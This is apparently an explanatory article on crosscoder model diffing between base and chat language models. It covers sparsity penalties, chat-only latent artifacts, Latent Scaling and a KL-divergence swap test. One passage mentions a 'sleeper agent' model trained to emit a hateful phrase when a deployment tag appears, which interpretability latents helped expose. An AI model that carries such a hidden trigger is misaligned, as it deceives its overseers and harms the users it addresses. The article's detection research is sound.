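# Testing whether crosscoder latents labelled chat-only cause chat behaviour

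## Crosscoders and the claim that a latent exists only in the chat model

Developers usually make a conversational language model in two stages. First they train a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. This produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives and answers a question only when an answer is the likely continuation. Then they train the same network further on instructions and dialogue, which is called fine-tuning or chat-tuning, to produce a *chat model*. The second stage typically takes far less compute, but it produces much of the useful behaviour, along with some unwelcome behaviour such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

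*Model diffing* is the study of what fine-tuning changed inside a network. If fine-tuning changes only a little, a researcher may be able to study just the changes, as a software reviewer reads only the lines that differ between two versions of a program. A *crosscoder* is a model-diffing tool that breaks the internal states of the base model and the chat model into one common list of concepts and gives each concept a separate component in each model. Some concepts have almost no base-model component. Concluding that fine-tuning created these concepts, and that they make the chat model behave like a chat model, requires assumptions that become clear only from how the near-zero component arises.

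### Activations, dictionaries and latents

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes every token through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector called the *residual stream*, which each layer takes as input and adds its output to. Here, an *activation* is the value of that vector at one layer for one token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model with 26 layers, an activation is a list of 2,304 numbers.

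Those numbers mean little individually. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents many more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Each concept has a direction in activation space, and the directions overlap, but this causes little interference because only a few concepts are present on any given token.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a dictionary, usually with far more entries than the activation has dimensions, that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few entries. An entry, or *latent*, consists of a decoder vector (its direction) and a strength on each token, which is zero for most tokens. When training goes well, a latent is active on some recognisable kind of text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe one that is active when the user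 states something false. (Anthropic's researchers write "feature" where others write "latent".)

### One set of strengths, two decoder vectors

An ordinary SAE describes one model at one layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, generalised it to several sets of activations at once. For a comparison of a base and a chat model, a researcher runs the same text $x$ through both and collects the two activations at the same layer for the last token, $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x)$. The encoder turns the pair into a single strength for each latent $j$:

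$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x) + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}}$ are trained encoder vectors, $b_j$ is a trained constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same strengths:

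$$\widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}(x) = \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}} + f_1(x)\,\mathbf{d}_1^{\text{base}} + f_2(x)\,\mathbf{d}_2^{\text{base}} + \cdots$$

$$\widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}} + f_1(x)\,\mathbf{d}_1^{\text{chat}} + f_2(x)\,\mathbf{d}_2^{\text{chat}} + \cdots$$

The vectors $\mathbf{b}^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}$ are trained constants.

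The *error* for each model, $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}$ or $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}}$, is whatever its sum leaves out. Both models share the same strengths, so in the dictionary a latent can differ between them only in its two decoder vectors, $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$.

The encoder reads both models' activations, and the equations don't tie $\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}}$ to $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$. A latent whose base decoder vector has length zero can therefore still get its strength, on some tokens, from the base model's activation. The label "chat-only" describes only the latent's decoder vectors.

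### Two ways to enforce sparsity

A dictionary with no limit on how many latents it may use would rebuild the activations well and explain nothing. Lindsey and colleagues impose the limit with an L1 penalty, that is, a cost proportional to strength. Write $B_j$ and $C_j$ for the norms, that is, the lengths, of latent $j$'s base and chat decoder vectors. The training loss, in the version that Minder and colleagues use, is then

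$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}(x)\|_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}}(x)\|_2 + \mu \sum_j f_j(x)\,(B_j + C_j)$$

where $\mu$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. (Lindsey and colleagues square the error terms.) The decoder norms belong in the penalty because the optimiser could otherwise dodge it by halving every strength and doubling every decoder vector.

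The penalty adds the norms of the two decoder vectors. An alternative is to concatenate the vectors and take the norm of the result, as an SAE trained on the stacked activations would. The sum creates a much stronger incentive to delete a small base component. For example, if a latent's chat decoder vector has norm 1 and its base decoder vector has norm 0.1, the sum is 1.1 and the joint norm is about 1.005. Setting the base vector to zero lowers the sum by 0.1 and the joint norm by about 0.005, a twentyfold difference. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments and suggested that the joint norm may be preferable when nobody needs to find model-specific features.

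The other rule, BatchTopK, caps the number of active latents directly. For a batch of $n$ tokens and a target of $k$ latents per token, training computes for every token and latent the scaled strength

$$v(x, j) = f_j(x)\,(B_j + C_j)$$

and keeps the $n \cdot k$ largest values in the whole batch. All other strengths become zero. Because the quota applies to the batch, one token can keep many more than $k$ latents and another fewer. The loss then consists of the two errors plus a small auxiliary term that brings inactive latents back into use, with no charge for long decoder vectors. After training, a fixed threshold on $v$ replaces the ranking. Minder and colleagues estimate it from the smallest values that survived in the training batches.

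Recent work favours BatchTopK. For example, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses it on the grounds that the L1 penalty can make a concept shared by both models look specific to one.

### The relative norm difference

To sort the latents, Minder and colleagues compare the two decoder norms, $B_j$ for the base model and $C_j$ for the chat model, with a score that they take from Lindsey and colleagues:

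$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{C_j - B_j}{\max(B_j,\, C_j)}\right)$$

The score runs from 0 (the chat decoder vector is zero) through 0.5 (the two vectors have equal length) to 1 (the base decoder vector is zero). Latents with scores from 0 to 0.1 are *base-only*, those from 0.4 to 0.6 are *shared*, and those from 0.9 to 1 are *chat-only*. Latents with other scores have no label.

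Suppose a latent has a chat decoder vector of length 2.0 and a base decoder vector of length 0.1. The difference in length is 1.9, and dividing it by the larger length gives 0.95. The score is then ½ × (1 + 0.95) = 0.975, so the latent counts as chat-only. If the base length were 0.4, the score would be exactly 0.9 and the latent would still qualify. A latent can therefore be labelled chat-only when its base decoder vector is up to a fifth as long as its chat decoder vector.

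Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use a different score that is easy to confuse with this one. They divide one decoder norm by the sum of the two. The latent with lengths 2.0 and 0.4 scores 0.9 on the relative norm difference but 0.83 on theirs, so a threshold for one score does not apply to the other. They also report that an exact zero practically never occurs in a standard crosscoder. In their comparison of a Llama and a Qwen model, the 500 latents weighted most towards Llama had a median score of 0.88, so a typical one still had a Qwen decoder vector about 13 per cent as long as its Llama one.

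### How the claim arose

In October 2024 Lindsey and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, and its base model. The latents fell into three obvious groups by relative decoder norm. Most were shared between the two models, while the two outer groups each held between four and five thousand latents, at most half a per cent of the dictionary. The researchers interpreted these outer groups as features that the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning.

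The picture understandably convinced people, because the scores formed clean clusters with an obvious interpretation. If fine-tuning only strengthened or weakened existing concepts, we would expect many intermediate scores. Some of the latents' contents fitted too, since some base-specific latents were for exchanges between a human and an assistant of a kind that Claude's training discourages. But Lindsey and colleagues called the results very preliminary and their examples cherry-picked, and they could not immediately interpret most of the model-exclusive latents. They also found a few thousand shared latents whose two decoder vectors pointed in unrelated or even opposed directions. They suspected that in those cases the chat model uses an old concept in a new way. If so, part of what fine-tuning changed is in the shared latents, which the chat-only label doesn't cover.

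Kissane and colleagues soon replicated the three clusters on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version with an L1 crosscoder of 16,384 latents. Minder and colleagues later sorted those latents using their own cut-offs and counted 265 chat-only, 98 base-only and 14,652 shared. The remaining 1,369 fell in ranges that have no label. Kissane's team had trained without Gemma's official chat template, whose special tokens mark where the user's and the model's turns begin and end. Minder and colleagues suggest that this and the smaller dictionary may explain the low chat-only count, since many of the chat-only latents in their own crosscoders are active mainly on those tokens.

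Exclusive latents turned out to be systematically hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) compared smaller Claude 3 Sonnet-like base models with fine-tuned versions and found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many responded to several seemingly unrelated kinds of text.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the penalty for two decoder vectors but reduces the error in two models. An exclusive latent incurs half the penalty and brings half the reduction. If the reduction outweighs the penalty, the shared latent therefore yields twice the net gain for the same single slot. When slots are scarce, an exclusive latent gets one only if it is active very often, which is easiest when it combines several concepts. They tested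 this explanation on synthetic activations built from known concepts. With 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, the exclusive ones were active more often. They argue that slots are always scarce for real models.

BatchTopK does not remove this pressure. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model (1.2 in total) beats a chat-only latent that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone.

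Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also tried a remedy. They reserved about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as explicitly shared, with identical decoder vectors for both models and a penalty of a tenth to a fifth of the usual size, so that they could absorb what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive latents became sparser and mostly interpretable. In a comparison with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase when a deployment tag appears, about 90 per cent of the interpretable exclusive latents related to that behaviour. This is decent evidence that the outer clusters can contain latents tied to a real difference in behaviour, but it does not show that any given latent in an ordinary chat-only cluster is tied to one.

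The researchers also found that the two outer clusters in Anthropic's models were nearly equal in size and similar in content, which is harder to reconcile with the original reading that one holds what fine-tuning added and the other what it removed. They reproduced this symmetry in synthetic data by drawing all concepts from a common pool and letting some of them be active at different times in the two models. The crosscoder then put equal numbers of shared concepts in each "exclusive" cluster. They regard this as only a plausible partial explanation, and Kissane's unequal counts suggest that the symmetry may be specific to Anthropic's models or training set-up.

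### From a short decoder vector to a cause of behaviour

The number of latents labelled chat-only can depend on the sparsity rule used in training, which is a reason for caution about the label. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the same layer of the same two Gemma models, each with 73,728 latents and a similar number active per token. Changing the sparsity rule reduced the number of chat-only latents from 3,176 to 134.

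| Crosscoder | Latents | Base-only | Shared | Chat-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet, L1 | 1,000,000 | 4,000–5,000 | nearly all others | 4,000–5,000 |
| Kissane's, Gemma 2 2B, L1, as Minder and colleagues count it | 16,384 | 98 | 14,652 | 265 |
| Minder and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B, L1 | 73,728 | 1,437 | 53,569 | 3,176 |
| Minder and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 73,728 | 5 | 62,373 | 134 |

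The number of chat-only latents varies by a factor of more than twenty with the crosscoder's training rule, even though the fine-tuning is the same, so it cannot simply be a count of what chat-tuning added. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues similarly observe that exclusive features do not appear in the L1 crosscoder if the penalty uses the joint length of the two decoder vectors instead of the sum of their norms.

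The argument from the score to the claim is weak in two places. The first is the inference from the decoder vector to the base model. A chat-only latent contributes little or nothing to the reconstruction of the base activation, but this doesn't show that the base activation lacks the concept. The concept may be left in the reconstruction error, or other latents may reconstruct it. A test by Jiralerspong and Bricken illustrates that a zero decoder vector doesn't guarantee that a concept is exclusive to one model. They built a crosscoder that reserves a block of latents for each model and fixes the other model's decoder vectors for those latents at exactly zero, then ran it on synthetic data with known concepts. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives too, including shared concepts placed in a block reserved for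 one model.

The second inference that can fail is from activations to behaviour. Even if a concept is absent from the base model's activations, the chat model's later layers may not use it. Decoder norms can't show whether they do, because the crosscoder is trained to reconstruct activations without regard to what the model writes. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether their features reflect real differences in how the models process information or more superficial differences in representation.

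Some later researchers use the score to shortlist latents. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, rank latents by relative decoder norm, take the top three, and then add or subtract each one's decoder vector while the model is writing. This second step provides evidence that the score cannot. Testing whether a chat-only latent contributes to chat behaviour requires adding it to activations that lack it, or removing it from activations that contain it, and measuring the effect on the output.

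## How the sparsity penalty creates false chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues found 3,176 chat-only latents in a crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty, but only 134 in one trained with BatchTopK. They attribute much of the gap to two artifacts of the L1 loss. In *Complete Shrinkage*, the penalty drives a latent's base decoder vector to zero even though the base model represents the concept more weakly. In *Latent Decoupling*, the base decoder vector is zero because other latents already reconstruct the concept for the base model. In both cases, the latent's relative norm difference is at or near 1, so it is labelled chat-only even though both models have the concept.

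### Complete Shrinkage

A single latent is enough to show the mechanism. The following numbers are an illustration and use a simpler loss than the real one. Suppose that on certain tokens the chat activation contains 1.0 unit of some concept and the base activation contains 0.3 units, in the same direction. Let $p$ be the amount that the latent puts into the base reconstruction (its strength times its base decoder norm) and $q$ the amount that it puts into the chat reconstruction. With squared errors, the loss is

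$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.0 - q)^2 + \mu\,(p + q)$$

No term contains both $p$ and $q$, so we can minimize over each separately. Increasing $p$ slightly from zero lowers the error term at a rate of 0.3 and raises the penalty at a rate of $\mu$. The best value is therefore $p = 0.3 - \mu$, or zero once $\mu$ reaches 0.3. The best value for the chat model is $q = 1.0 - \mu$.

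With a penalty of 0.3, the base contribution is exactly zero and the chat contribution is 0.7. Rebuilding the whole base component would add 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the loss as penalty, whereas leaving it out adds ½ × 0.3² = 0.045 as error. The latent now has a relative norm difference of 1, and the 0.3 units of the concept remain in the base model's error.

The label changes well before that point. Without a penalty, the two contributions would be 0.3 and 1.0, so the score would be 0.85 and the latent would get no label. A penalty of 0.125 reduces them to 0.175 and 0.875. The base vector is now a fifth as long as the chat vector, which raises the score to 0.9 and makes the latent count as chat-only.

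The penalty does this because it subtracts the same fixed amount from both sides, which removes a larger fraction of the weaker side. A penalty on the joint norm, $\mu\sqrt{p^2 + q^2}$, would multiply both sides by the same factor. In this example, with $\mu$ at 0.3, the contributions would be about 0.21 and 0.71, and the score would stay at 0.85. This fits what Mishra-Sharma and colleagues observed, that exclusive latents disappear under a joint norm.

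In the loss that Minder and colleagues use, the error terms are unsquared lengths and thousands of latents contribute to reconstruction, so the break-even point also depends on how much error the other latents leave. The loss still penalizes every unit of base decoder norm. Ordinary SAEs have a milder version of this problem, called shrinkage or feature suppression, in which an L1 penalty makes a latent's contribution too small (as in the fall from 1.0 to 0.7 above). The problem does more harm in a crosscoder because researchers treat the decoder norms as evidence about the models.

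The artifact probably affects the base side more often than the chat side. Minder and colleagues found that Gemma's chat activations generally have larger norms than its base activations, so the chat model amplifies even shared concepts. This may partly explain why their L1 crosscoder has more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones.

### Latent Decoupling

The other artifact can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose both activations contain 10 units of it on the same token. One shared latent with strength 10 and two decoder vectors of length 1 incurs a penalty of $10\mu(1 + 1) = 20\mu$. Two latents of strength 10 could replace it, one with decoder lengths of 0 for the base model and 1 for the chat model, and the other with the reverse. Their total penalty is the same, $10\mu(0 + 1) + 10\mu(1 + 0) = 20\mu$.

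The reconstructions are identical too, so training with the L1 loss doesn't favour the shared latent over the pair. The only difference is that the pair uses two active latents instead of one, and the L1 loss doesn't count active latents.

In this simple case the pair does occupy an extra slot in the dictionary, and a crowded dictionary should still end up with the shared latent. That changes if the concept is present on overlapping but different sets of tokens in the two models, which is the case that Minder and colleagues analyse. Take 100 tokens on which at least one model carries the concept, always at 10 units. An interpretable dictionary would have three latents for it: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only, each active on its own group of tokens. But the L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with just a chat-only latent and a base-only latent:

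| Which model carries the concept | Tokens | Active latents per token, three-latent solution | Active latents per token, two-latent solution | Penalty per token, either solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 1 | 2 | 20μ |
| Chat model only | 30 | 1 | 1 | 10μ |
| Base model only | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10μ |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** | **160** | **1,600μ** |

The two-latent solution now uses one fewer slot, so it is the better solution when slots are scarce. Its chat-only latent is active on 90 tokens, and on 60 of them the base model also represents the concept. A researcher who takes the zero base vector to mean "new in the chat model" would be right on 30 of the 90 tokens.

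In the simplest form of Latent Decoupling, a base-only latent represents the same concept as the chat-only latent. The base model may also represent the concept through several latents that add up to the right direction.

### What BatchTopK changes

BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of latent strengths per batch, so each active latent takes up a place that another could use. In the table's example, the two-latent solution takes up 160 places and the three-latent solution takes up 100, which frees 60 for latents that reduce the error elsewhere. The ranking also favours the shared latent, because its scaled strength is 20, while each latent in a pair has a scaled strength of 10 and is more likely to be dropped. However, the three-latent solution needs an extra dictionary slot, which limits how often training can use it.

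BatchTopK removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage because its loss does not penalize decoder norms. In the one-latent illustration, $\mu$ is then zero and the best base contribution is the full 0.3. Decoder norms affect only the ranking, where a longer base vector makes the latent more likely to be selected. Kassem and colleagues give these two artifacts as their reason for using BatchTopK.

Minder and colleagues tried to remove BatchTopK's bias towards shared latents by giving each model its own quota and ranking the latents by that model's decoder norm alone. As they expected, the variant produced more chat-only latents. But the additional ones showed more Latent Decoupling, and the number of latents that passed their checks did not rise. This may be because a shared latent takes one place in each quota, and so does a pair of latents, one chat-only and one base-only. The two arrangements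 therefore take up the same number of places, just as they incur the same penalty under L1.

### Latent Scaling

Complete Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, while Latent Decoupling leaves it in the base reconstruction, where other latents represent it. Minder and colleagues developed a check, *Latent Scaling*, that measures how much of a latent's chat decoder vector is present in the error and how much in the reconstruction.

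For a latent $j$ and a set of target vectors $\mathbf{y}_i$, one per token, the method finds the multiple of the latent's chat contribution that fits the targets best:

$$\beta_j = \underset{\beta}{\text{argmin}} \sum_i \left\| \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{y}_i \right\|_2^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{y}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2\, \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

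This is an ordinary least-squares coefficient. It depends on both how strongly the concept appears in the targets and how reliably it appears when the latent is active. Suppose a latent is either inactive or active at strength 1, its decoder vector has length 1, and the targets contain the concept either at size $\alpha$ or not at all. Then $\beta_j$ is $\alpha$ times the share of the latent's active tokens on which the targets contain the concept.

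Minder and colleagues compute the coefficient for four sets of targets and form two ratios, each with the base model on top:

- The **error ratio** is the base model's coefficient divided by the chat model's when the targets are what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the *other* latents. Latent $j$ has to stay out of the subtraction, or its own contribution would be missing from the chat remainder. A high value indicates Complete Shrinkage.
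- The **reconstruction ratio** is the same quotient with each model's full reconstruction as the targets. A high value for a chat-only latent indicates Latent Decoupling.

The earlier examples show why both ratios are needed. For the shrunken latent, the base remainder contains 0.3 units of the concept and the chat remainder contains 1.0, so the error ratio is 0.3. This is the true proportion, which the decoder norms did not show. The reconstruction ratio is zero because nothing rebuilds the concept for the base model. For the chat-only latent in the table, the error ratio is zero because the base-only latent has removed the concept from the remainder, but the reconstruction ratio is 0.67 because the base reconstruction contains the concept on 60 of the latent's 90 tokens.

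A chat-only latent counts as *chat-specific* if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second cut-off is looser because latents overlap in direction, so part of a latent's chat vector will appear in the base reconstruction by chance. For example, the BatchTopK latent that is active when a user states something false has an error ratio of −0.01 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.33. The latent for questions about the model's personal experiences has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43 and would fail if the cut-off were slightly stricter. The cut-offs are judgement calls, so the counts that Minder and colleagues report at other thresholds are useful.

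They also checked the Latent Scaling ratios against a more direct measure. For the latents of the L1 crosscoder, they measured how much the scaled latent reduced the squared error in the base model and in the chat model. The ratio of these two reductions correlated strongly with the Latent Scaling ratios.

### How many labels fail

Minder and colleagues computed the reconstruction and error ratios on Gemma 2 2B over 50 million training tokens, with a sample of shared latents for comparison. Many of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the same range as the shared latents, and some error ratios reached about 0.5. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of the chat-only and shared latents did not overlap, and the chat-only latents had error ratios close to zero.

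They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. Two pairs each matched a chat-tuned Llama model with its base version. The other two each matched a model already tuned for chat or reasoning with a more narrowly fine-tuned version of it. Meditron3 is Gemma's chat model trained further on medical text, and Nemotron is a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model trained further with reinforcement learning. For these pairs, "chat-only" becomes "fine-tuned-only", with the same cut-off of 0.9 on the relative norm difference.

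| Model pair | L1: labelled | L1: judged false | BatchTopK: labelled | BatchTopK: judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron3 (medical) | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | none to judge |
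| DeepSeek distilled Qwen 1.5B and Nemotron (reasoning) | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | none to judge |

In this table, a latent is "false" if its ratio, which Minder and colleagues describe as the reconstruction ratio, is above 0.6. This standard is more lenient than the one for chat-specific latents, so a latent with a ratio of 0.55 fails the chat-specific test but is not counted as false. The share of L1 latents that fail the chat-specific test should therefore be at least as high as the table's percentages.

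The L1 result is hard to dismiss because about half of the labels or more are false in every pair. The narrow fine-tunes have the highest false rates, as expected if little in them is new and the artifacts appear anyway. The BatchTopK result is good for Gemma, but there is less evidence for the other pairs. Minder and colleagues report false rates of 0.0 per cent for the medical and reasoning pairs, but the crosscoder labelled no latents in either. The rate for the smaller Llama model is based on 17 latents.

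A crosscoder could also achieve a low false rate by labelling very few latents chat-only, and the bias towards shared latents pushes BatchTopK that way. The counts at other thresholds suggest that its 134 labels miss some latents. In the Gemma pair, the BatchTopK crosscoder has 301 latents with ratios below 0.2 and 979 with ratios below 0.4, so hundreds of latents are barely present in the base model but score too low on the relative norm difference to get the label. The L1 crosscoder has 13 and 201. By this measure, BatchTopK finds more latents that are nearly absent from the base model, even though it labels far fewer.

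BatchTopK also finds more of them in the other pairs at nearly every threshold, though the numbers for narrow fine-tuning are small. Below 0.6, it finds 158 against 35 for the medical pair and 22 against 2 for the reasoning pair.

Some of the difference in latent counts between the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders could come from factors other than the sparsity rule. To get the Gemma crosscoders to converge, Minder and colleagues started the L1 decoder vectors at a length of 0.05 and the BatchTopK ones at 1.0. The BatchTopK crosscoder also reconstructs held-out activations better, explaining about 88 per cent of their variance, compared with about 84 per cent for the L1 crosscoder. Still, both artifacts follow from the form of the L1 loss, and they also appear in Kissane's separately trained L1 crosscoder. In that crosscoder, 17.7 per cent of the 265 chat-only latents have reconstruction ratios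 within the central 95 per cent of the range for shared latents, and the error ratios are even higher than in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder.

### Why a stricter norm cut-off doesn't help

Keeping the L1 crosscoder and accepting only latents whose base decoder vectors are closest to zero does not reliably exclude false chat-only latents, because the relative norm difference predicts Latent Scaling results poorly in that crosscoder. Minder and colleagues looked up the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios in the norm ranking and found only a limited relationship.

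Some genuine chat-only latents are near the bottom of the ranking by relative norm difference. The researchers list four interpretable L1 latents that pass both cut-offs, including one for requests beyond the model's knowledge and one for questions about Gemma itself. These four rank between 2,558th and 3,143rd of the 3,176 chat-only latents, so a stricter cut-off would remove them before most others. They are hand-picked examples, but they show that genuine latents need not have the shortest base vectors. Relative norm difference is a much better guide in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where it correlates at 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio.

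Under L1, the rank correlation between a latent's activation frequency and its error ratio is 0.83, so the chat-only latents that activate most often tend to be the ones that Complete Shrinkage affects most. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explained the high frequency of exclusive latents by competition for slots. The correlation suggests that, in an L1 crosscoder, some of these latents represent common concepts but are missing a base vector. Minder and colleagues see no such correlation under BatchTopK, although model-specific latents often activate more frequently than shared ones there too.

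The affected latents are also harder to interpret. To measure this, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B explain each latent from text on which it was active. They then scored how well the explanation separated new examples from similar text on which the latent was inactive. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with the highest ratios scored markedly lower, while those with low ratios scored about as well as latents from BatchTopK. The two artifacts therefore partly explain why a chat-only cluster may be full of uninterpretable latents.

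### Twin latents

If Latent Decoupling splits shared concepts into pairs, some of the pairs should appear in the dictionary. Minder and colleagues compared the chat decoder vector of every chat-only latent in the L1 crosscoder with the base decoder vector of every base-only latent. In 109 pairs, the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no such pairs, even when the search covered every latent with a relative norm difference below 0.6.

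Twins with the same direction can be active on different text, so the researchers also computed a divergence score for each pair. They counted a token as a high activation if one latent exceeded 70 per cent of the pair's maximum, and called that activation lone if the other latent was below 30 per cent. The score is the share of high activations that are lone. It is 0 if the twins are always active together and 1 if they never are.

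About 60 per cent of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts, and some were almost never active together. Others overlapped substantially, as Latent Decoupling predicts. The pairs that rarely coincide suggest that the two models represent a concept in the same way but use it on different text. A chat-only latent of this kind can pass Latent Scaling even though fine-tuning did not create the concept, because the base activations don't contain the concept on the tokens where the latent is active. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoders can't distinguish a concept that chat-tuning added from an old one that it moved to new contexts, so "chat-specific" covers both.

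The 109 pairs are also far too few to account for the 2,132 L1 latents judged false. For most of these, a combination of latents, rather than a single twin, presumably represents the concept in the base reconstruction.

### Presence and causal effect

Latent Scaling measures a concept's presence at one layer, so, like the decoder norms, it can't show whether the chat model's output depends on that concept. A latent that it rejects as chat-only may even have a large effect on the output. In the shrinkage example, the concept is more than three times as strong in the chat model as in the base model. An increase of that size could easily change a response, even though both models represent the concept.

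The ratios therefore predict which latents are worth testing, and swapping latents into base activations can check that prediction. When Minder and colleagues ran this test, Latent Scaling identified the more influential L1 latents, but the relative norm difference did not.

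## How the swap test measures the gap between base and chat behaviour

The swap test starts from a base-model activation, puts selected latents into it, and runs the upper layers of the chat model on the result. If the latents carry something that the chat model's output depends on, the output should move towards what the chat model normally produces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, an early version of *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts*, which the same team presented at NeurIPS 2025. They partly wanted to find out whether changing only the most chat-specific latents could turn the base model into the chat model with little compute.

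### The procedure

The test needs a text that exists in advance. In the main experiment this is a set of 512 conversations, with user requests from a dataset that Ding and colleagues published in 2023 and replies that Gemma 2 2B's chat model wrote. For each token of a reply, the test goes as follows:

1. Run the base model and the chat model on the same text up to that point and record both activations at layer 13. The numbering starts at zero, so this is the output of the fourteenth of Gemma's 26 layers.
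2. Give both activations to the crosscoder's encoder, which computes the strength $f_j(x)$ of every latent.
3. Choose a set $S$ of latents and use their strengths and decoder vectors to turn the base activation into an altered activation, $\mathbf{h}_S(x)$.
4. Run the chat model on the text again, but overwrite its layer 13 activation with $\mathbf{h}_S(x)$. The remaining twelve layers continue from there and give a probability to every possible next token.
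5. Compute the KL divergence between these probabilities and the ones that the unaltered chat model gives.

One variant of the test alters only the template tokens, which implies that the ordinary version alters every position. If so, the upper layers also receive altered activations from earlier tokens through attention, and the chat model's lower layers can affect the output only through the latents that the researchers put in.

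Minder and colleagues average the divergence over the full reply and, separately, over its second to tenth tokens. The early average is useful because base and chat models differ most at the start of a reply. It excludes the first token so that the comparison with the template variant is fair.

### KL divergence and the recovered share

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token $t$, it is

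$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\, \ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. In the swap test, $P$ comes from the altered run and $Q$ from the unaltered chat model.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, "I" and "Sure", and the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. When its upper layers run on the plain base activation, they give 0.5 to each. The divergence is

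$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511$$

Now a swap changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. The same calculation gives −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154. The *recovered share* is the fraction of the original divergence that the swap removed:

$$R_S = 1 - \frac{D_S}{D_{\text{none}}} = 1 - \frac{0.154}{0.511} \approx 0.70$$

Here $D_S$ is the divergence after the swap and $D_{\text{none}}$ is the divergence with plain base activations, which Minder and colleagues call the *None* condition. They report the same quantity as a percentage reduction in divergence.

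In the example, the probability of "I" moved halfway from 0.5 to 0.9, yet the recovered share is 70 per cent, so the measure can't be read directly as a share of behaviour. The recovered share can also be negative. If a swap lowered the probability of "I" to 0.4, the divergence would rise to 0.751 and the recovered share would be about −47 per cent. Because the published percentages compare average divergences, a few tokens on which the outputs differ greatly can outweigh many on which they barely differ.

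The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. With the altered run first, it is large when that run gives substantial probability to a token that the chat model almost rules out. It is smaller when the altered run gives little probability to something the chat model might have written. For example, if the chat model gives two openings equal probability and the altered run gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 0.64 with the altered run first and 1.61 with the chat model first.

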